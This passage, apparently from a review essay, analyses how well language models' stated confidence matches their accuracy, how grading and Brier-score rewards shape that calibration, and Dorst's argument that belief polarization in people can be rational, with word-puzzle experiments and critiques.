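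The table averages the paper's figures for individual models. Its last two columns compare five models that their makers market as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. To find the calibration error, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, take the distance between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those distances, giving larger groups more weight, so overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel out underconfidence in another.

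| Question set | Confidence | Correct | Calibration error, reasoning models | Calibration error, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 84% | 59% | 18.6 points | 39.5 points |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% | 15.4 | 20.2 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% | 3.7 | 15.0 |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 91% | 96% | 6.4 | 6.7 |
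| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 82% | 94% | 14.0 | 15.5 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles, where GPT-4o was 86% confident and right 36% of the time. This is the hard-easy effect again, and Dorst's simulations showed that some of it appears even in a perfect reasoner when researchers sort tests by score. HaluEval also gave the models misleading evidence, because its prompt presented each answer as one the model had already given, although about half of the answers were deliberately false. That might justify some of Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence of 96%, but its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, got the same prompt and averaged 60%.

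### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval so that they could change the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks how old they will be when they die. The model also has to give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers don't wait for anyone to die. They work out the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. For a guess of $k$ years and a radius of $r$, it is

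$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex and current age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ for someone who gets there. A guess of 78 with a radius of one year, for example, is right if the person dies at 77, 78 or 79.

The models' guesses were good, with an average chance of being right within a few points of the best possible 56.8%. Their confidence was much worse. It averaged 34.2% for a radius of one year, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a radius of 20 years, where the true probability was 92.0%.

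Dorst's main excuses for miscalibration don't explain the overconfidence at LifeEval's one-year radius. Bad luck can't explain it, because the scores are calculated from probabilities rather than particular deaths. Sorting questions by difficulty can't explain it either, because the radius sets the difficulty in advance and is stated in the question. A perfect reasoner who knew the life tables would be calibrated at every radius. A model that hasn't memorized the tables has plenty of evidence that ages at death are spread over several decades, so it shouldn't give a three-year window a one-in-three chance. This makes LifeEval better evidence of real overconfidence than a trivia quiz. The underconfidence at 20 years is easier to excuse, since a model that is unsure where the deaths are centred should be a little less confident.

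Some models hardly adjusted their confidence to the radius. Michael and colleagues measure a question's difficulty by the chance that even the best guess is wrong. If a model's confidence never changed, its overconfidence would rise by about one point for each extra point of difficulty. For Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, it rose by 0.996 points. The average rise was 0.73 points for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. The correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.48 for chat models and 0.94 for reasoning models.

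Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check every response, including its own, for signs of specific table values. It found strong signs in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. But it found almost none in the two Claude reasoning models, whose calibration errors of 4.0 and 6.3 points were still lower than any chat model's. So memorization probably doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage in calibration. On science trivia and reading comprehension, however, they were hardly better calibrated than the chat models.

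### Newer models

Later models are better calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested in June 2026 were more confident than accurate, by as much as 29 points. In the July group, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 5.7 points less confident than accurate. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that calibration improved across generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models that judge other text, at least with the paper's own prompts. But GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident on a different task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, it was about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time.

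ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% can expect to score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, which is possible even for a fairly accurate model: one that is right 60% of the time and always certain scores 0.40. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards knowing the answers, so their ranking mixes the two.

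Some of the questions were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models mostly gave their confidence as 25%, as a cautious person would, but were right far more often than that. Their answers must have drawn on some clue that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

Language models are still overconfident when they give ranges. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics and give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, which is worse than people usually do with 90% ranges. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. One sample question, about the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness,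 uses the phrase "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase covers only sampling error, which is small when hundreds of people have responded. A model that interpreted the phrase this way would give a narrow interval however unsure it was of the true value.

It is unclear whether more reasoning improves calibration. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning made calibration worse, by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for a Claude model. But this comparison used only questions that the models got wrong at every depth. Any confidence on such questions counts as error, so the result shows that confidence rose with more reasoning, but not whether it rose as much on questions the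 models got right.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A language model first learns to predict text. This stage tends to produce good calibration, because badly calibrated probabilities make predictions worse. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage, and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests developers want their models to do well on contribute to overconfidence.

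Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains a model to score well on such tests is teaching it to state guesses as if it knew the answer.

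Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, so a model that is 60% likely to be right should answer, gaining 0.2 points on average. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). The same model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

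"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that test instructions should state how confident a model must be before answering, because without that threshold no model could be best for every user. One user may want a rough guess, while another may want no answer unless it is nearly certain. The paper also recommends penalizing wrong answers in the main benchmarks, since a developer whose model guesses less could otherwise lose more on those benchmarks than it would gain on a separate hallucination test.

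### Rewarding the true probability

A developer can also reward a model directly for stating its chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 0.6. If the model reports 0.9, its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33. If it reports 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. In general, a model that reports $q$ when the true probability is $p$ has an expected loss of

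$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't reduce the first term by changing its stated confidence, and the second is zero only when it reports $p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Mehul Damani and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Their method subtracts the Brier loss, so a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. In the example above, the expected reward is 0.27 if the model reports 0.9 and 0.36 if it reports 0.6. An honest report has an expected reward of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

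Other proper scoring rules can give a model a higher reward for a knowingly wrong answer than for an honest attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns about log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. With $p$ at 0.6, an honest report has an expected log loss of 0.67, so the expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07. The model could instead get a reward of almost zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence near zero. The Brier score avoids this because the expected reward for an honest report is $p^2$, which is never negative.

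This reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Multiplying their scores by $1-t$, where $t$ is the confidence threshold for answering, makes a right answer worth $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, without changing when the model should answer. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above the threshold, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer is worth $q - q^2/2$ and a wrong one $-q^2/2$. This is half the reward that Damani and colleagues use, so rewarding a model for abstaining at the right times, over all thresholds, amounts to rewarding it for stating the right probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models on an average of this kind.

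*SanSi* (2026) tests a Brier-type reward on a small model that chooses among fixed options. In three training runs, calibration error was 9.3, 7.1 and 6.4 points with the reward, against 9.9, 10.0 and 7.9 with supervised training, in which the model learns directly from the correct answers. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% without it. The gain is modest, and the comparison doesn't show how much better a Brier-type reward is than the usual right-or-wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the correct answers are known, a developer may as well train on the scoring rule directly, since that reaches the same optimum with less random variation. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this for confidence that a model states in words or numbers, while *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning and adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

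### Judging a reasoner and choosing a training target

A developer should correct a miscalibrated model even though, by Dorst's argument, its confidence may have been rational. Dorst grants that calibration scores help people do better in future.

We judge a reasoner by what she should have concluded from the evidence she had. Training is meant to improve later answers, and the marks on earlier ones are new evidence about how to do that. Georgie, the student with the outdated textbook, was reasonable to trust it. Once she has seen her marks, she should be less sure of her geography, but that doesn't mean she was ever irrational. Similarly, the term $(q-p)^2$ in a model's expected loss is equally large whether the error came from bad reasoning or bad data. Someone deciding whether to check a model's medical advice needs to know how often the advice is right when the model is 90% confident,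 whatever the cause of its errors.

If a model has been right 70% of the time when it stated 80% confidence, that record is evidence about its next answer. A model trained to take the record into account is therefore still reporting what its evidence supports. The objection that this training teaches insincerity would be fair if the developer had picked the number to please users.

Calibration training can still go wrong. Questions that earlier models got wrong make a model look more overconfident than it usually is, so a developer who trains mainly on them may make it underconfident. A thousand questions that all depend on one outdated document are also a much smaller test than they seem, because the same error can affect every answer. For some purposes, a narrow range is more useful than a wide one that is more likely to contain the answer, and the developer can then ask for a best guess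 and a probability separately.

Calibration shouldn't be the only training target. A model that was right 79% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by stating 79% confidence in every answer, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones, so it is a better training target than calibration error.

### When calibration doesn't carry over

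The simplest correction is to lower a model's confidence by the average gap. In Michael and colleagues' study, that would mean subtracting nine points from every answer's confidence. On LifeEval questions with a radius of one year, average confidence would fall from 34.2% to 25.2%, closer to the true 9.6% but still far above it. With a radius of 20 years, it would fall from 80.5% to 71.5%, and the gap from the true 92.0% would grow from 11.5 points to 20.5. A correction therefore has to depend on how hard the question is, which requires the model to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

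Even a correction that allows for difficulty can fail on a new subject. Dorst expects people's evidence to be misleadingly strong on some subjects and misleadingly weak on others. Suppose that when a model's evidence supports 80% confidence, it is right 70% of the time in chemistry and 90% of the time in history. If the developer trains it on chemistry alone, it may learn to state 70% in such cases. Its confidence would then match its accuracy in chemistry, but in history its calibration error would rise from 10 percentage points to 20, and the Brier loss from miscalibration would rise from 0.01 to 0.04. The developer can avoid this by training the model on both subjects and giving it some way to tell them apart.

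Programming languages seem to differ in a similar way. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. Confidence exceeded accuracy most in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, while in Python and JavaScript the models tended to be well calibrated or underconfident. A developer who checked calibration only on Python would miss the problem. *SanSi* also includes a small test of transfer to tasks close to those in training. The calibration error was still lower with the Brier-type reward (12.9 points) than with supervised training (14.9), but higher than in any of the three runs above.

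The best predictor of a wrong answer may also vary with the task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, their ability and the effort each task took. The effort rating predicted failure best on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while the ability and confidence ratings did better on tasks that mostly needed recall. A developer who trains only the confidence rating may be neglecting a more useful rating.

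Instead of retraining the models, Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals afterwards, using conformal prediction. For each model, level of effort and dataset, they set aside 30% of the responses and divided the error in each estimate by the width of its interval. They then found a value that about 95% of these ratios didn't exceed. If that value is 2, an interval 10 points wide becomes one that extends 20 points to either side of the estimate. On the remaining questions, the new intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time in most cases. But the method guarantees this coverage only if new questions resemble the ones set aside, so a correction based on personality surveys isn't guaranteed to work for blood pressure.

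If the ranking is sound, a correction like this may be all a model needs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but still helped separate likely successes from likely failures. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. For a randomly chosen pair of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, there is a 71% chance that it had given the settled one the higher probability, compared with 50% for random guessing. A developer could use those results to correct the model's confidence on other conjectures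 in geometric analysis, but would have less reason to trust the same correction in number theory.

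## Belief polarization in people: evidence that is hard to interpret

Belief polarization occurs when two people who disagree see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in the view they already held. It concerns how confidence changes, whereas calibration compares confidence with the facts at a single moment. Psychologists have often called polarization irrational, because the same evidence should bring people's views closer together.

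In the best-known demonstration of belief polarization, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. On scales from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

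The ratings are easier to trust than the students' accounts of changing their minds. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same results. But they point out that the original design had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how far their opinions had moved. They know of no replication that measured opinions before and after and found polarization. When they randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies, opinions moved toward the findings people had read. Conservatives' belief in deterrence fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each study that found no deterrent effect, and liberals' belief rose by 0.3 points for each study that found one. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization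 after mixed evidence happens, but infrequently.

The most reliable result is that people rate studies more highly when the findings agree with what they already believe. This can be reasonable in itself, just as it is reasonable to doubt a thermometer that reads 45°C on a cool day.

### How shared evidence can drive Bayesians apart

People whose beliefs move apart after seeing the same evidence may still be following Bayes' rule. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, imagine Alice and Bob glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and seeing that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player and Bob becomes less confident. Without uncertainty about another fact that affects what the evidence means, such as who is playing white, two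 people who agreed on how likely each hypothesis made the evidence would have to change their beliefs in the same direction.

The death-penalty experiment might work the same way. Suppose Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder but 20% confident that most experts think so, while Bob is 20% confident that it deters murder and 80% confident that most experts think so. Both believe that each study has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer if the experts are right, and that the experts' prejudices reduce this chance to 50% if they are wrong.

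Two studies then have an 18% chance of conflicting if the experts are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and a 50% chance if they are wrong, so a conflict is evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts probably deny deterrence, so the conflict raises her credence in deterrence from 80% to 88%. Bob thinks they probably accept it, so the conflict lowers his from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out this reasoning, not that the students used it.

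In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) go further and argue that we should often expect polarization from unbiased Bayesians in the experiments that have found it. People can even move apart on several questions at once. In an example from *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2026), the best economic policy is either liberal or conservative, and so is the best immigration policy. One person gives a probability of 3/8 to both being liberal, 1/8 to both being conservative and 1/4 to each mixture, so her credence that the liberal policy is best is 5/8 on each issue. She then learns that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, which rules out the mixtures and raises her credence to 3/4 on each issue. For someone with the opposite leanings, the same evidence lowers that credence from 3/8 to 1/4. But Danenberg proves that some stronger kinds of polarization, which involve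 combinations of issues, can't arise from Bayesian updating on shared evidence.

Polarization can arise in a third way, because paying attention takes effort and people differ in how much they expect to gain from it. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) describes two people betting on whether A or B is true, who are initially 70% and 30% confident in A. A free clue that is right 60% of the time points to A, which moves them to 78% and 39%. A better clue, right 80% of the time, costs a tenth of the prize. It would raise the first person's chance of winning only from 78% to 80%, but the second person's from 61% to 80%, so only the second person buys it. If it points to B, her confidence in A drops to 14%. The gap between them has then grown from 40 points to 64, although both had access to the same two clues.

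Real people may polarize less than the Bayesians in these examples. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated Jern and colleagues' experiment with 314 adults, who had to diagnose a patient from two conflicting test results. The researchers told two groups different things about how common the possible diseases were, so that in either group an ideal reasoner's confidence in the more likely type of disease would rise from 65% to 83%. About 45% of participants became more confident in their first diagnosis, compared with 31% in a control condition, but the average change in confidence was about the same in both conditions. A model limited to two candidate diseases at a time fitted people's answers best. In this experiment, limited memory seems to have kept people's beliefs closer together than Bayes'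 rule would have.

### Predicting one's own change of mind

None of the Bayesians in these examples could have predicted which way they would move. Before Alice reads the two studies, they might agree or conflict:

| Results of the two studies | Alice's probability | Her credence in deterrence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both find deterrence | 30% | 96% |
| They conflict | 40% | 88% |
| Neither finds deterrence | 30% | 54% |

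Her average later credence is 80%, the same as her starting credence, as the martingale property requires. If she had known that the experimenters would show her conflicting studies, she would already have been at 88%. The average later credence also equals the starting credence for the person who bought the second clue. She was 39% confident when she bought it, with a 43% chance of rising to 72% and a 57% chance of falling to 14%.

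Dorst thinks real people can often predict which way their beliefs will move. In 1961 G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study in philosophy. He had no view on whether some statements are true purely because of what they mean, but he knew that most Oxford students thought so and most Harvard students didn't. Once he chose Oxford, he could guess that he would come to think so too, although his choice of university was no evidence about the question.

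Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* makes this argument more carefully. In its example, Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the claims, so he is also 50% confident that they are either both true or both false. He is about to get interested in politics, and he knows that most people who do so accept both claims or reject both. If he sees a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are true, and another 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are false, then his expected later credence that they are either both true or both false is at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, compared with his present 50%.

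Nathan could avoid the problem by treating the claims as linked from the start, on the ground that a party that is right about one issue is more likely to be right about another. Dorst has a general argument against this. The covariance of two claims measures how far they go together in someone's credences. If Nathan satisfies the martingale property, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}^{*}(A,G)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(P^{*}(A),\,P^{*}(G)\big)$$

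where the asterisks mark his later credences. The last term is positive, because he expects to end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. So he must expect the claims to seem less closely linked later than they do now, which Dorst regards as bizarre.

It isn't always bizarre. If Nathan thinks that one party is right about everything but doesn't know which, the two claims are tightly linked for him now. Once he has settled on a party, he will be sure about each claim separately, so learning about one will no longer change his view of the other. But the argument does succeed against someone who has never thought about the connection, which probably describes most people new to politics.

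### A failed search for a word

If every rational person must satisfy the martingale property, Nathan and Cohen were irrational. Researchers have since used the property to score language models, so it matters whether rational people must always satisfy it. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) argues that they don't have to when their evidence is ambiguous.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to judge whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. P_A_ET can be (the answer is "planet"), while P_G_ER can't. A fair coin decides which kind of string she gets, and heads means it can be completed. Her credence that the string can be completed should therefore always equal her credence in heads, which starts at 1/2.

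Suppose that when there is a word, Haley finds it half the time. A quarter of the time she will find one, and her credence will go to 1. The rest of the time she will fail. Failure has a total probability of 3/4, of which 1/4 comes from words she has missed, so by Bayes' rule her credence should drop to 1/3. On average it stays where it was:

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac12$$

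Dorst thinks this leaves out how the string looks. Some strings look as though they ought to make a word, and Haley can reasonably be swayed by that. But she can't be certain whether a string really has this look or she is imagining it. In his simplified model, a string is word-like exactly when there is a word. If Haley misses the word, her rational credence that there is one is 2/3 instead of 1/3.

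| Situation | Probability | Credence in the standard case | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The average has risen to about 58%, which breaks the martingale property. This happens because finding a word gives Haley clear evidence, while a failed search leaves her unsure what to think. Her credence rises a lot when there is a word and falls only a little when there isn't.

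Haley's evidence is ambiguous because she is unsure whether she has responded to it rationally. If she were certain that she had, she could notice that her credence is 2/3 and conclude that there must be a word, since 2/3 is rational only if there is one. But she might have reached 2/3 by mistake, and the rational credence might be 1/3.

### Why the drift might still be rational

If every predictable drift counted as rational, wishful thinking could too, so Dorst adds a condition. Before the search, Haley must expect to do at least as well on any given decision by waiting and using her later credences as by deciding immediately. Suppose someone offers her a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if there is a word. She should refuse it before searching. If she waits until after the search, then in the model she buys the ticket whenever there is a word and refuses it whenever there isn't, for an average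 profit of 20 cents. In the standard case, she buys it only when she has found the word, and her average profit is 10 cents.

Her expected accuracy also improves. Staying at 1/2 would give her a Brier score of 0.25, while her expected score after the search is 0.167 in the standard case and 0.083 in Dorst's model. Dorst proves that if people can always be sure what the rational response to their evidence is, then his condition and the martingale property are equivalent. If they can't, an update can meet his condition and still have a predictable direction.

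So far the drift is only an average over possible outcomes. Haley can be confident that her view will change only if she works through many puzzles. After several hundred, her average credence that a coin landed heads will be about 58%, so she will be almost certain that more than half the coins did. She began 50% confident of that and could predict the change. Thomas, who gets solvable strings when the coin lands tails, will become almost certain of the opposite.

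This result violates the original condition, because Haley can foresee being almost certain of something that has a 50% chance of being false. Dorst therefore weakens the condition so that an update has to help only with decisions about the question a person should care about, which here is how the coins landed and how the searches went. The weaker condition allows Haley to forget the letter strings. Once she has forgotten one, she can no longer reconsider it, so the best she can do is keep the credence she ended up with. That settles her doubt about what the credence should be, and she can start the next puzzle afresh. Each search looks worthwhile when she comes to it, even though she would have turned down the whole series at the outset.

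Dorst thinks politics is like this. He went to a liberal university and got better at spotting evidence that guns are dangerous, while an old friend in a conservative town got better at spotting evidence that guns keep people safe. They can often agree about a particular shooting or act of self-defence. But neither can remember all the cases that formed his general opinion, so they can't compare their evidence to settle whether guns make people safer overall.

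### Testing the word puzzles

To test whether real people drift in this way, Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each person got evidence about four coin tosses, and some got it by working on word puzzles. Half of the people in this puzzle group were "Headsers", who got a solvable string when the coin landed heads, as Haley did. The other half were "Tailsers", who got one when it landed tails.

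The other participants saw marbles drawn from urns. For the Headsers in this group, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed heads, and no black marble if it had landed tails. A black marble therefore proved that the coin had landed heads, while any other colour was weak evidence for tails. This evidence was as lopsided as the evidence from the word puzzles in the standard case, but people could work out exactly how strong it was. If weak evidence alone caused the drift, the urns should have produced it too.

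| Evidence | Headsers' average confidence in heads | Tailsers' average confidence in heads | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points | 0.70 |
| Urns | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points | 0.24 |

The gap was clearly larger with the word puzzles. Averaging each person's four answers before comparing the groups removes some of the noise and increases the gap to 1.58 standard deviations.

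The experiment gives good evidence that word puzzles polarize people, but weaker evidence that ambiguity is the reason. The model predicts that people who miss a word will be more confident than people whose string has no solution. Dorst's planned test found averages of 42.0% and 39.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Many participants who said they had found a word weren't very confident in it, so he recalculated the averages, counting people as having found a word only if they were 100% confident. The averages were then 52.3% and 44.6%, as the model predicts, but he hadn't planned this version of the test.

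A simpler explanation is that people underrate their own ability to find words. Suppose Haley finds half of the words that exist but thinks she finds only a quarter. After a failed search, Bayes' rule will give her a credence of 3/7 that there is a word, instead of 1/3. Her average credence across all searches will then be 57%, close to what the Headsers reported. The urn task can't rule this out, because participants knew the contents of the urns and didn't have to estimate their own skill.

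It is also doubtful that the participants' updates made them more accurate. Dorst reports that squared error (the Brier score) fell from 0.25 to about 0.17, but he calculated this from the average answer in each group. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that variation included, the average participant's score was still about 0.25, which is what they would have scored by leaving the slider at 50%.

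### From word puzzles to confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. In the death-penalty experiment, it may have led people to look harder for flaws in studies they disagreed with, which is called selective scrutiny. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that this is reasonable because surprising results deserve more attention. But he adds that people who know they are doing it should allow for it. If someone looks for flaws in only one study, any she finds will be in that study, even if the others are flawed too.

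Dorst replies that looking for a flaw is like looking for a word. Finding a flaw is clear evidence against the study, but a person who finds none is left wondering whether she missed one. So scrutinizing a study lowers her confidence in its conclusion on average, even if she knows she is being selective about which studies she scrutinizes. She may also have a good reason to scrutinize the study she disagrees with. People tend to be better at finding flaws in evidence against their views, so she is more likely to get a clear answer.

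He simulated two groups of 100 people who all started out 50% confident in a claim. At each step, everyone scrutinized either a study that supported the claim or one that opposed it, choosing whichever they expected to improve their accuracy more. One group had a 60% to 90% chance of finding any flaw in an opposing study and a 10% to 40% chance in a supporting one. The other group had these chances reversed. Average confidence in the claim ended at 60% in the first group and 39% in the second.

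So people who care only about accuracy can come to look biased, if the theory of ambiguity is right. But Dorst built a large difference in skill into the simulation, and the groups drifted further apart as he increased that difference. The simulation doesn't explain how two people with no opinions become good at finding different flaws.

For that he turns to the arguments people hear from those around them. He suggests that it is easier to recognize a good argument as good than a bad one as bad. "Whenever Jack has a gun, it's a weekend, and today is Monday" proves that Jack has no gun today. "Every weekend Jack has a gun, and today is Monday" doesn't, but it can look like proof at a glance. In another simulation, one group heard only arguments for a claim and the other only arguments against it. The first group ended at 65% and the second at 33%.

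Dorst points to several findings that fit this account. For instance, telling people to be unbiased does little to stop them favouring their own side, but getting them to scrutinize both sides equally helps. Someone who thinks selective scrutiny is irrational would expect the same result, so it doesn't show which view is right, but equal scrutiny is a practical remedy on either view.

### Should people correct a drift they can foresee?

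If a person knows that her opinion will rise, it seems she could just raise it now. A commenter on *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with a betting example. In Dorst's model, Haley should be willing to sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on heads. She also expects that after the search she will value a ticket that pays $1 on tails at about 42 cents. If she agrees now to sell the second ticket at that price, the buyer pays 92 cents for the two tickets and is certain to receive $1.

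But Haley should refuse, because she now thinks tails has a 50% chance, so the second ticket is worth 50 cents to her, whatever she expects to think later. She would have to accept 42 cents only if her present credence had to match the one she expects to have later, and whether it must is what is in dispute. Dorst also cites a proof that no pair of bets with fixed terms, one offered before the search and one after, can guarantee her a loss.

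Haley can still lose money on average. Suppose a buyer waits until each search is over and then buys a tails ticket at whatever price Haley considers fair. She will charge about 42 cents on average for tickets that pay out half the time, and lose about 8 cents on each. The proof doesn't cover this case because the price changes with her credence.

Haley could also do better by deciding at the start to lower her credence by 1/9 after every failed search. Her credence would then be 2/9 when there is no word and 5/9 when she has missed one. Her average credence would return to exactly 1/2, and her expected Brier score would improve from 0.083 to 0.074. To follow this plan, she needs to know only whether she has found a word, and doesn't have to judge whether the string is word-like.

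Dorst rules out plans like this in a footnote, where he assumes that Haley can only keep her old credence, switch to some fixed one, or adopt the one his model recommends. He can add that once she has searched, the higher figure is her best estimate, so lowering it will look like a mistake to her. Her earlier and later judgments do conflict, but it seems odd to side with the later one when she knew all along how such searches tend to go.

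The assumption is more plausible in politics, where nobody marks people's answers and they rarely learn how far they have drifted. A forecaster who trains on thousands of marked puzzles could learn to correct the drift.

The post itself raises the objection that ambiguity disappears once we say exactly what Haley observes. Even if she doesn't know whether a string is word-like, she knows whether it feels word-like to her, and she can have a credence about how often that feeling is right. Suppose she gets the feeling with two-thirds of the words she misses and a third of the strings that have no solution. After a failed search, her credence should then be 1/2 if she has the feeling and 1/5 if she doesn't. Averaged over all searches, including those that succeed, her credence is again exactly 1/2. The post accepts that real people will drift, because nobody can keep track of credences about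 every possible observation, but treats this as a sign of imperfect reasoning.

Dorst answers that this assumes people can always tell for certain what they have observed, including how a string feels to them. He thinks they often can't, and that rationality shouldn't require it. Critics use "rational" for a reasoner who can easily identify her own evidence, while Dorst uses it for people as they are, so the two sides disagree more about the word than about people. A drift that nobody could have corrected shouldn't count as irrational. Haley's drift is harder to excuse, because simply subtracting 1/9 would have removed it.

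### Other causes of polarization

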